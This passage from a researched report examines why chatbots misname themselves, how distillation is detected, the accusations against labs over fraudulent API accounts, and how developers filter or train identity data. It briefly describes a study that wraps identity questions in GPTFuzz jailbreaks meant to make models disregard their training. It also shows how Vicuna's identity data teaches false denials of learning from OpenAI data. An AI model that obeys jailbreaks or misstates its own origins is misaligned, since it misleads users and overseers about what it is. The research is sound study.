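The same study ran a second test on five models, focusing on the prompts that had produced the most errors. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite again mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the MiniMax, DeepSeek and Mistral models answered falsely, they named a wider range of companies. If a single teacher's answers had dominated each model's training, we would expect one false name to dominate too. But role-play prompts also encourage models to guess, which could explain the wider range.

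DeepSeek's models show the clearest change in which chatbot they falsely name. V3 called itself ChatGPT in most of Beyer's attempts in 2024, whereas V4 Pro named Claude in all three of The Stochastic Parrot's. The two tests used different wording and produced only eleven answers in total. Still, the results fit the idea that a false name reflects whichever chatbot's answers were common in the training text, where Claude's answers have had more time to accumulate. The change could equally have come from examples that a developer collected deliberately.

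On current evidence, Claude is now a common false name alongside ChatGPT but has not replaced it. To show that it had, researchers would need to ask many models the same plain question, without a system prompt, and repeat the test as new versions appear.

### Knowing the family but not the version

Even when a model names the right company, it may fail to identify which of the company's models it is. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" in December 2026. He used no system prompt and let each model give several guesses with probabilities.

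The models could identify their family as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, or their tier, the label that separates Anthropic's small Haiku models from its larger Sonnet and Opus models. Variengien notes that the system prompt supplies this information in an ordinary chat product.

OpenAI's models made the same kind of mistake earlier. *I'm Spartacus* records that GPT-4, when accessed through OpenAI's API, identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Much of the text GPT-4 learned from described those older models, and little of it could have described GPT-4. A model family's name is easier to learn because it stays the same across releases, and both old web pages and new identity data repeat it.

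Variengien also gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but the models' views of themselves barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out the date at which its knowledge ended and concluded that it must be a model released after that date. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on outside evidence, and a person with no memory of the model's training could have done the same.

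The models were no better at judging their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models tended to underestimate themselves. Variengien suggests that they may base their self-descriptions more on pretraining text about earlier models than on anything they did during their own training. He presents these as quick experimental results.

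## Whether a wrong name shows that a model was distilled

A model can learn to call itself by the wrong name in at least four ways, and only one requires its developer to set out to copy a rival. When a chatbot wrongly calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, many users conclude that its developer trained it on the other chatbot's answers. They are sometimes right, as with Vicuna, whose developers trained it that way and said so.

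| Explanation | How the name gets into the model | Whether the model learned from the named chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distillation | The developer collects the chatbot's answers and trains on them | Yes, on purpose |
| Web route | Crawled pages contain the chatbot's answers | Yes, by accident |
| Shared public dataset | The developer downloads a collection that someone else compiled | Often, perhaps without the developer knowing |
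| Familiar name | News and forum posts about chatbots mention one name more than any other | Not necessarily |

These explanations overlap. Anyone can download a copy of the ShareGPT conversations, so a developer could fine-tune a model on ChatGPT's answers without opening an OpenAI account. That is technically distillation, but people who accuse a company of distilling a rival's model usually mean that the company itself sent the model many questions.

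### What different outputs can rule out

In 2023, some of iFlytek's critics thought Spark was simply ChatGPT under a new name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* tested this kind of theory on 27 models. The researchers prepared 77 questions about identity and stopped questioning a model once an answer matched a type of identity confusion. Seven models (25.93%) gave such an answer, most often by naming the wrong creator. Spark, which iFlytek had fixed by then, was not among them. Neither were the four models the study classed as fine-tuned, all versions of Llama 2.

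To find the cause, the researchers compared how the models write. They used questions from HC3, a collection that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and recorded how often each part of speech appeared in a model's replies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech for one model, and q₁, q₂ and so on are those for another, the distance between the two models is

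d = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …)

Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. The researchers left out Hailuo AI, one of the seven models that had given a wrong name, because it had no programming interface. They compared the outputs of the other six with those of the models whose names the six had used, and found significant differences. They concluded that the six were separate models and that the wrong names came from hallucination, in which a model makes up a plausible answer, rather than from copying.

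The evidence supports only the first of those conclusions. If a product simply passed its users' questions to ChatGPT, its answers would be about as close to ChatGPT's as two sets of ChatGPT's own answers are to each other. A large distance is therefore evidence against a renamed copy, but not against training on some of ChatGPT's answers. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 answers, and ChatGPT wrote 5,000 of them, including nearly all the answers about identity, the model will mostly write like the other 95,000 and still say that OpenAI made it.

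The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked similar on some questions and much less similar on others. The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith. They treated secret use of another company's API as malicious and outside their scope, so they never tested deliberate distillation against the alternatives.

Hallucination is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain where the made-up name came from. Any of the four explanations in the table could account for that.

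The same study surveyed 208 people about wrong names. About 30% thought the model might have plagiarised another, while slightly more blamed wrong information in the training data (36%) or a fault in the model's design (34%). About half said they would be disappointed in the developer. A developer can also lose users over a wrong name even if it copied nothing. Across seven kinds of task, the number of people willing to keep using a model fell by 35% to 41%, depending on the type of confusion, but by only 14% when the model made a mistake such as saying that 3.11 is larger than 3.8.

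### Questions that try to get past identity training

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. Using tests of identity and similarity, they reported that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

The identity test starts from 50 prompts, such as "Which team or company developed you?" and its translations. A program called GPTFuzz puts each question inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model disregard its training, and builds new jailbreaks from the ones that worked. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the facts about the tested model's maker. The loose score is the share of attempts that produce any contradiction, while the strict score counts only answers in which the tested model claims to be another known model.

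DeepSeek V3 had a loose score of 34% and a strict score of 25%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus also gave many suspicious answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. When Lee and colleagues counted only cases where the answer contained identity-related words and the prompt did not, DeepSeek V3's score dropped to 7%. The jailbreaks may therefore have suggested some of the wrong names, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their templates involve role-play or strong hints.

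For the similarity test, a judge model rated how closely each model's answers matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The prompts covered general reasoning, mathematics and ShareGPT conversations. Lee and colleagues also measured the overlap in two-word sequences.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Two-word overlap |
|---|---|---|
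| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.14 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.72 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

To check that distillation raises the similarity score, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its score on the general prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Some of that rise may come from memorisation, since the training and test data were the same. Even if distillation always raises the score, a high score can have other causes, because two capable models solving the same mathematics problem will often write similar solutions.

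Microsoft's Phi-4 is a useful check because Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. On the judge's ratings, it ties for fifth, below DeepSeek V3 and both Qwen models. On two-word overlap, it ranks first, above even the other version of GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 drops to seventh. Because the ranking depends so much on the measure, it can't establish which of the undeclared models were distilled from GPT-4o.

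They also found that Qwen-Max referred to Claude in 32% of its strict errors, while the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. Qwen-Max also tended to refuse the role-play before identifying itself as Claude, in wording very similar to Claude's own. A wrong name combined with the named model's way of refusing is better evidence of training on that model's answers than the name alone, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba collected the answers or a crawler did.

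### How much a wrong name should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a wrong name. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of new models are deliberately distilled from a rival, that 40% of those name the wrong developer, and that 15% of the others do too. If a model names the wrong developer, the probability that it is one of the distilled models is

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.225 ≈ 53%

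Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be distilled, and 120 of those would give a wrong name. Of the 700 that were not distilled, 105 would also give a wrong name. So a wrong name raises the estimated probability that a model was distilled from 30% to 53%, which is a real increase but only slightly better than even.

The probability that a model giving a wrong name was distilled depends heavily on how often undistilled models make the same mistake. If 35% of undistilled models did so because the web contained so many chatbot answers, the probability would be only 33%. Nobody has measured the rate for either distilled or undistilled models, because developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for researchers to tell which models were distilled.

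Asking a model its name again adds less evidence than it seems to, because the answers aren't independent. If they were, three wrong answers in a row would raise the probability in the example to 89%. But a model that learned from ordinary web pages to associate chatbots with OpenAI will also repeat the wrong name. Beyer's eight questions to DeepSeek V3 showed how consistently it called itself ChatGPT, but not how it learned to do so.

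### Why a correct name proves little

In the same example, a correct name would lower the probability of distillation from 30% to about 23%. This effect nearly disappears if developers use identity data to train their models so well that only 2% of the distilled ones and 1% of the others give a wrong name. A correct name then lowers the probability only to 29.8%.

Lee and colleagues ran their identity test on base models and on the chat versions built from them to measure how much can be hidden by later training.

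| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

They describe this as base models having a higher degree of distillation, which can't be literally true, because a chat version has learned from everything its base model learned from. The further training changed what the model calls itself, but not what it had already been trained on. The table also conflicts with the similarity ranking, because the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave the most wrong names in the table, but Llama 3.1 70B came last in the ranking.

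Phi-4, which has an acknowledged teacher, did well on the identity test. Under the jailbreaks it mostly answered that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI, and Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft had carefully prepared the model's identity data. A model can also fail an identity test without having had a teacher.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Better tests ignore what a model calls itself and examine how it predicts text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, start with a suspect model, an earlier version from the same family, and several candidate teachers. They put public prompts to each candidate and collect the answers. Then they calculate the average loss per token that the suspect and its earlier version have on those answers, using the same kind of loss that developers minimise in fine-tuning.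 A candidate's score is

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

A high score means that the suspect has become much better than its predecessor at predicting that candidate's answers. In an invented example, the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.20 for the earlier version to 0.90 for the suspect, while the loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The suspect predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did its predecessor, perhaps because B writes plainly. The score is 0.30 for A and 0.08 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

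The researchers tested this on students they had trained themselves, so they knew the right answers. They combined four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved on their base models. They added a fourth candidate teacher as a decoy, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. When the researchers used the suspect's loss alone, without the earlier version, they identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. All 19 results were statistically significant, with p-values of about 10⁻⁷⁰ or lower.

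When the real teacher may be missing from the list of candidates, Rawat and colleagues accept the top candidate only if, on each of two separate sets of prompts, it beats the runner-up by a margin set from known examples. Among the teachers they tried for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 was the best match.

The method needs a suitable earlier version of the model and the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, tested only a single teacher in the last stage of training. The subtraction helps account for chatbot text learned from the web, because it cancels whatever both versions learned from the same pages, but it would not cancel chatbot text that entered the pretraining data between one version and the next.

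### Training models with a known history

An investigator can also build the comparison from scratch. Chen and Du (2026) trained 100 "shadow models" for *Poster*, a short conference paper. They trained 50 on the written reasoning of a teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 50 on reference answers that the teacher had not produced. All 100 started from the same small Llama model and used the same 500 questions.

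The test measures how well a suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question, for example by the average log-probability it gives the teacher's tokens. Call that measurement g. The shadow models show which values of g to expect from each group, so the evidence from question i is

λᵢ = log (probability of g if distilled / probability of g if independent)

The total, Λ, is the sum over all 500 questions. Finally, the test counts how many of the M independent shadow models have a total at least as high as the suspect's:

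p = (1 + that number) / (M + 1)

With 50 independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. Adding up the evidence across questions was essential because a single question barely separated the groups. When Chen and Du trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, the evidence weakened, but a version of the test with 20 shadow models per group still flagged them at about the 0.05 level.

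This p-value limits how often the test will flag an innocent developer, which a wrong name can't do. But the limit holds only if the shadow models resemble the suspect. Chen and Du assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure, and that the investigator has questions the developer actually trained on, perhaps from the teacher's logs. Training 100 copies of a frontier model would also be very expensive. And the test considers only two histories, so a model that learned from a third company's reasoning fits neither group, and the experiment doesn't show how the test would classify it.

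### Watermarks that survive distillation

A teacher model's developer can prepare evidence of distillation by watermarking the model's text. A secret key steers the teacher's random choices among likely tokens without changing each token's overall probability. Readers can't see the pattern, but a student trained on enough of the text picks up a faint trace of it.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a way to find that trace from a suspect's answers alone. Their detector works in four steps:

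1. It collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts, along with answers that the teacher produces under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
2. It feeds each set of answers to a small separate model and records how that model's parameters would have to change to make the answers more likely.
3. It removes the changes that ordinary, unwatermarked models' answers also call for.
4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's.

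If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first, so it ranks first by luck only once in 1,000 tests. At that false-positive rate, the detector caught 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier detector caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

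Failing to find the watermark means much less. With the harder, three-token watermark, the detector did no better than chance when 10% or less of a student's fine-tuning examples carried it. It also missed nearly all students that had received further fine-tuning on clean reasoning data. All the students had learned mathematics from the teacher, and the detector found little when Chang and colleagues tested some of them on programming or general chat.

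Because the detector is weak at low concentrations, a few stray web pages are unlikely to trigger it, so a positive result suggests that the teacher's text made up a large share of the training data. The result can't show who collected that text, since a developer might have bought it or downloaded it from a third party. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, so the method can't explain why a model released before then called itself Claude.

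### Account records and the firms' replies

Only the company that runs the teacher model can see who queried it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
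| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

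If these records are accurate, they are far better evidence of deliberate collection than a model's statements about itself. They would also show that the quantities were large enough to matter, since even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about twice the number of conversations that LMSYS used for Vicuna. The records can't show which answers ended up in a finished model.

There are reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic competes with the accused companies, has not published the logs, and used the accusation to argue for export controls, which it already supported. It is also hard to attribute requests to the accused companies because they allegedly bought access through resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

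None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

In June 2026, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. His first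 point is true, and Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, but this doesn't address whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists distillation among the misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDEZ, Anthropic accused seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, and now attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale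 distillation.

The best-known wrong name is DeepSeek V3's claim to be ChatGPT. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that its web data contained OpenAI's answers. Both accounts could be true, and either would be enough to make the model call itself ChatGPT.

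The names models give don't correspond closely to the account records. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, the model that named Claude every time came from DeepSeek, which had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies accused in February. MiniMax had by far the most, but its model's answers varied.

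## Filtering the phrases and training in a new identity

To keep a model fine-tuned on another chatbot's answers from using that chatbot's name, a developer can apply a phrase filter, which removes training examples that contain listed words, or add identity data, which consists of examples with the right name, or do both. LMSYS wrote code for both methods when it developed Vicuna in 2023. The code is public, so anyone can check what each step does to a given conversation.

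### What Vicuna's cleaning script removes

The cleaning script prepares ShareGPT conversations for training. It converts web page code into plain text, drops duplicates, and deletes leftovers from ChatGPT's interface, such as the "Copy code" button label. Its phrase filter has only two entries, "openai" and "chatgpt". If either appears in any message, including the user's, the script drops the whole conversation, regardless of capitalization.

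A typical answer such as "I am a large language model trained by OpenAI" contains "openai", so the script removes that conversation. Another, "As an AI language model, I don't have opinions", contains neither entry, so it stays in the training data. The filter therefore catches claims about who made the model, but not claims about what kind of system it is or what its limits are.

| Invented message | Match | Result |
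|---|---|---|
| "I am a large language model trained by OpenAI." | "openai" | Drops the conversation |
| "As an AI language model, I don't have opinions." | None | Keeps it |
| "How do I call the OpenAI API from Python?" | "openai" | Drops the conversation, including any useful answer |
| "I am Chat GPT, a model from Open AI." | None, because of the spaces | Keeps it |
| "I am GPT-4." | None | Keeps it |

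The filter does remove some disclaimers, because a common early form, "as a large language model trained by OpenAI", names the company. Most of those that remain name no company, so Vicuna would probably have learned the form hardest to trace to ChatGPT.

LMSYS cleaned conversations before splitting the long ones into segments, so a single mention of ChatGPT would remove an entire 40-message conversation. People often mention ChatGPT by name when talking to it, and many of the conversations removed this way probably had nothing to do with the model's identity.

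LMSYS later rewrote the script, keeping the same two entries and adding a check for replies that begin "Too many requests in 1 hour", an error message that had ended up in the data. The list of unwanted replies still did not include the disclaimer. This may have been an oversight, or LMSYS may have wanted to keep ChatGPT's refusals, many of which contained the phrase.

Users noticed the disclaimers that remained. Ecosyste.ms' *Chatbot Arena*, an index of activity on LMSYS's software, lists a question from someone who wanted to override or replace Vicuna's reply "I'm sorry, as an AI language model, I cannot". The index doesn't give the exact date or the version of Vicuna, but a nearby entry is a request to support MPT, a model released in May 2023, so the question probably dates from around then. The question doesn't show whether LMSYS had already applied the name filter to that version, but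 the filter would have left this reply in the data.

### Vicuna's 910 identity conversations

The filter removes every conversation that names OpenAI, which leaves few answers to "Who made you?" in the data. LMSYS added answers with a short script adapted from one for Koala, another chatbot built on LLaMA. The script has three groups of questions and answers, and pairs each question with every answer in its group.

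| Group | Example question | Questions | Answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "What is your name?" | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Maker | "Who built you?" | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Other models and companies | "Are you based on GPT-4?" | 68 | 12 | 816 |

The total is 9 × 5 + 7 × 7 + 68 × 12 = 910 conversations, about 1.3% of the 70,000 that LMSYS collected for the first Vicuna. That can be enough if the filter has removed the competing answers. Suppose the unfiltered data contained 200 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "Who made you?" with OpenAI's name. A model trained on those and the 49 conversations that name LMSYS would learn to name LMSYS only about 20% of the time (49 out of 249). Once the filter removes the 200, every remaining example names LMSYS.

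If LMSYS added the 910 conversations before cleaning the data, the filter would delete 144 of them, because 12 of the 68 questions in the last group contain "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT".

The identity data includes a version of the stock opening, used to introduce a name instead of a limitation. One of the answers about Vicuna's name begins "As a language model, I go by the name Vicuna".

Nearly 90% of the conversations are denials, because all 12 answers in the last group begin with "No". That is the right answer to "Are you ChatGPT?" but the wrong one to "Are you trained on OpenAI data?" and its five rewordings, such as "Have you been finetuned with OpenAI data?" These six questions account for 72 conversations that teach Vicuna to answer "No". According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT, in which ChatGPT had written the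 answers.

Most people who ask this question probably want to know whether the model learned from OpenAI's models, and for them the denial is false, although LMSYS could argue that the conversations came from users and not from OpenAI. LMSYS doesn't seem to have been hiding the source of the data, which it announced when it released Vicuna. The mistake more likely arose because the script uses the same questions and the same 12 answers for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Vicuna also learns to deny that Meta trained it, which is doubtful because Meta trained the underlying LLaMA model.

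A developer can train a model to deny that it learned from another model as easily as to give its own name, so a denial can be worthless as evidence against distillation. For Vicuna, the reliable source was the documentation rather than the model's trained answer.

Another weakness of the last group is that "Yes" is never the right answer. A model trained on these 816 denials might learn to answer "No" to any question that starts with "Are you", including "Are you Vicuna?" The code doesn't show whether this happened, but a few questions with "Yes" as the answer would have reduced the risk. All the questions are also in English and each one opens a new conversation, so Vicuna had no identity examples for someone who asked in Chinese or in the middle of a discussion about something else.

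### Names in prompts and speaker labels

Other developers put the model's name in the system prompt. LMSYS's software could run several chatbots, and its code includes their prompts. The prompt for Stability AI's StableLM gives the model's name and developer. The prompt for Baize, a chatbot from the University of California San Diego and Sun Yat-sen University, does the same and adds that Baize always declines to discuss controversial or sensitive subjects. Vicuna's prompt mentions only "an artificial intelligence assistant", so Vicuna could learn its name only from training.

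A system prompt that gives a model its name takes almost no effort to write and is easy to correct. But people who download the model can run it with a different prompt or none, and the name then disappears. Training on identity data stores the name in the model's weights, so it stays when the prompt changes.

Vicuna's prompt may have encouraged disclaimers, since a similar description of a helpful AI assistant was enough to make the Pythia base model refuse every harmful request. Even if LMSYS had removed every disclaimer from the fine-tuning data, the finished model might still have produced some.

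Koala's format put a speaker label before every message, and the chatbot's label was "GPT", the name of OpenAI's model family. Filtering the messages would not have removed this cue about the chatbot's identity, because the label was part of the format.

### How Marin's identity data describes its sources

Marin, a community project that develops open language models, took a more candid approach in 2026. Its contributors include developers from Stanford and the organisation Open Athena. In one of the project's identity examples, a user asks whether the model is basically a repackaged DeepSeek model. The answer acknowledges that the training data includes "data derived from open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Kimi, and GLM", all Chinese models that anyone can download. It then gives the model's own name and says that the Marin Community trained it.

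This answer distinguishes between who trained the model and whose text it learned from, while Vicuna's denials confuse the two. Likewise, if a user asks whether the model comes from NVIDIA, Marin's answer credits NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI with contributions but names the Marin Community as the trainer.

The examples also distinguish the developer from the company that runs the chatbot. Anyone can put an open model on a server, so its training data can't identify which company will provide it to a user. Marin's examples therefore name the developer and describe the provider as unknown.

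Marin's questions are more varied than Vicuna's. Some come from users who describe themselves as journalists or researchers, and others are short and informal. In some conversations, the identity question comes only in the second message. Some users make false claims, such as that the model is Google's Gemini, and the answers correct them. Training on such varied examples should generalize better to indirect questions, which produced many wrong names in *STEMMA*. The examples show only the intended answers, though, and the finished model may answer differently.

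Some of the answers don't fit their questions. One user asks how the model should introduce itself, and the answer lists its maintainers but omits its name. Another asks whether the model uses a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The answer is "That information is not known, so I should not guess." Marin's developers know whether it does, and even the name in the examples, "Marin's Latest MoE", describes part of the architecture. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

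That reply appears word for word in other examples. It is a reasonable answer to a question about a future release date, but a model trained on enough copies of it could start using it for questions it can answer, in which case Marin would have replaced an inherited disclaimer with a new one.

### Filters in later projects

By October 2023 some developers were filtering the disclaimer out of their training data. In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) used ChatGPT to build Corgi, a training set covering 45 school and university subjects. They applied 19 question templates to about 5,600 concepts, producing roughly 107,000 examples, then cut these to 66,000 by checking their relevance against Wikipedia passages. They also removed answers containing strings such as "As an AI ...", which made up 1% to 2% of the samples.

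That share is lower than the 9% of ChatGPT's answers that opened with a disclaimer in the 2023 study of health queries, probably because the questions were different. Lee, Cho and Yoo used only templates that test whether a student can remember, understand or apply something. They left out evaluation and creative tasks because these often produce subjective content or have no clear answer. Such tasks are also the most likely to draw the reply "I don't have personal opinions".

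The researchers call what they removed "refusal data" and describe it as illegal or unhelpful text. But a disclaimer is not necessarily a refusal, and the string match would also remove an answer that begins "As an AI language model, I don't have personal experiences" and then gives excellent advice.

Hugging Face discovered the problem in its Zephyr chatbot only after training it. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?" It also made capitalisation mistakes.

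"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" describes correcting the capitalisation in the UltraChat dialogues, then applying several filters to select helpful dialogues and remove unwanted replies. About 200,000 dialogues remained, or 14% of the original collection. Because this figure reflects all the filters together, we can't tell from it how common the disclaimer was.

Removing the phrase from one dataset doesn't help if another source contributes it. In *Does it say "as an AI"?*, an online discussion of a model built on Llama and Orca, a user named jackboot called the habit "very jarring and off putting" and asked whether the developers had filtered it out. The developers replied that they had not intentionally included "as an AI" in their tuning, but that the model might share the safety training of the models it was based on. Orca, a Microsoft model, had learned from OpenAI's models,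 so the phrase could easily have come through it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more selective policy. Google removes "mistaken self-identification data" from the data it uses to turn its base models into assistants, along with duplicates, unsafe answers and some personal information. It also includes examples that encourage hedging and refusals, so that the model makes up fewer false statements. According to the report, these examples improved scores for factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

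| Project | What the developers remove | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (2023) | Conversations containing "openai" or "chatgpt" | Not stated |
| Corgi (2023) | Answers containing strings such as "As an AI ..." | 1% to 2% of samples |
| Zephyr (2023) | Replies such as "I don't have personal experiences", and less helpful dialogues | About 86% of dialogues, for all filters together |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Examples in which a model misidentifies itself | Not stated |

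Google's category depends on what an example means, so a list of names can't capture it exactly. "I am ChatGPT" is a misidentification when Gemma says it about itself, but not when a user asks Gemma to translate the sentence into French. A filter has to use the context to tell the two apart. The report doesn't explain how Google does this.

It also mentions this filter only for assistant training. The pretraining filters it lists cover benchmark questions, unsafe text and passages the model might recite. Gemma 4's pretraining data runs to January 2025, so it may contain two years of published ChatGPT answers. Google may be relying on the later training to override whatever the base model learned from them.

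### What phrase filters miss

A phrase filter removes only the wordings its developer thought of. A rule that matched only "As an AI" would miss Zephyr's "I don't have personal experiences", as well as "I'm just a computer program" and many other paraphrases.

Even a filter that catches most disclaimers may change a model's behaviour less than expected. Suppose that a fraction q of the answers to some kind of question open with a disclaimer, and that the filter catches a fraction c of those. Removing them also makes the total number of answers smaller, so the remaining rate is

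q′ = q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

In the earlier invented example, 160 of 200 answers to opinion questions opened with the disclaimer, as did 40 of the other 9,800 answers. A filter that catches 90% of the disclaimers removes 144 of the 160 opinion answers that have one. That leaves 16 disclaimers among the 56 remaining opinion answers, or about 29%. Across the whole dataset, the rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. But the student model learns how to answer each kind of question separately, so it would still open nearly three in ten opinion answers with a disclaimer.

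A developer could easily miss the 16 that remain, because the filter doesn't match their wording and searching the cleaned data for the same phrases would find none. Asking the trained model for its opinion and reading the answers is a better check, and is roughly how Tunstall and colleagues found the problem.

Filters can also miss the disclaimer in other languages. The German sentence "Als KI-Sprachmodell habe ich keine Meinung" ("As an AI language model, I have no opinion") would pass both Vicuna's filter and an English string match. A student model trained on the filtered data might still use the disclaimer in German after it had stopped doing so in English. Company names are easier to catch because "OpenAI" usually appears in the same Latin letters in German and Chinese texts.

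### What phrase filters wrongly remove

Adding phrases to the filter catches more disclaimers but also removes more harmless text. A computer science answer that begins "As an AI system processes more examples, its predictions improve" contains "As an AI" but isn't about the model's identity. "I don't have personal experience" could appear in a cover letter that a user asked ChatGPT to write.

Filters can also remove disclaimers that are true and useful. If a user asks for today's share price and the model has no search tool, "As an AI assistant, I don't have access to real-time information" is a good answer. A filter that deletes every such reply leaves the student without examples of admitting that it can't look something up. Most of the remaining answers about share prices give a figure, so the student may learn to make one up. John Schulman's argument about imitation points to the same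 danger. Google included hedging and refusals in Gemma 4's training, which suggests that it took this risk seriously, although the report gives no separate figures for those examples.

Filtering out these phrases can also remove refusals. A filter for "as an AI language model" would have removed GPT-4's refusal to explain how to make a bomb, a response OpenAI considered correct. Even a small loss could matter, since the LIMA model learned to handle most sensitive prompts safely from a training set with only 13 refusals. Corgi's string match removed between about 700 and 2,100 examples, depending on whether the researchers calculated the percentage before or after the relevance check.

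Vicuna's filter does less of this damage because it removes refusals only when the conversation names OpenAI or ChatGPT. It would have removed a refusal like Grok's, which cited OpenAI's policy, but kept one that said only "I can't help with that". Tunstall and colleagues write that their work on Zephyr did not consider safety, including whether the model gives harmful answers. Some community datasets deliberately removed both refusals and the kind of disclaimers that winglian wanted reduced.

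### Editing answers instead of deleting them

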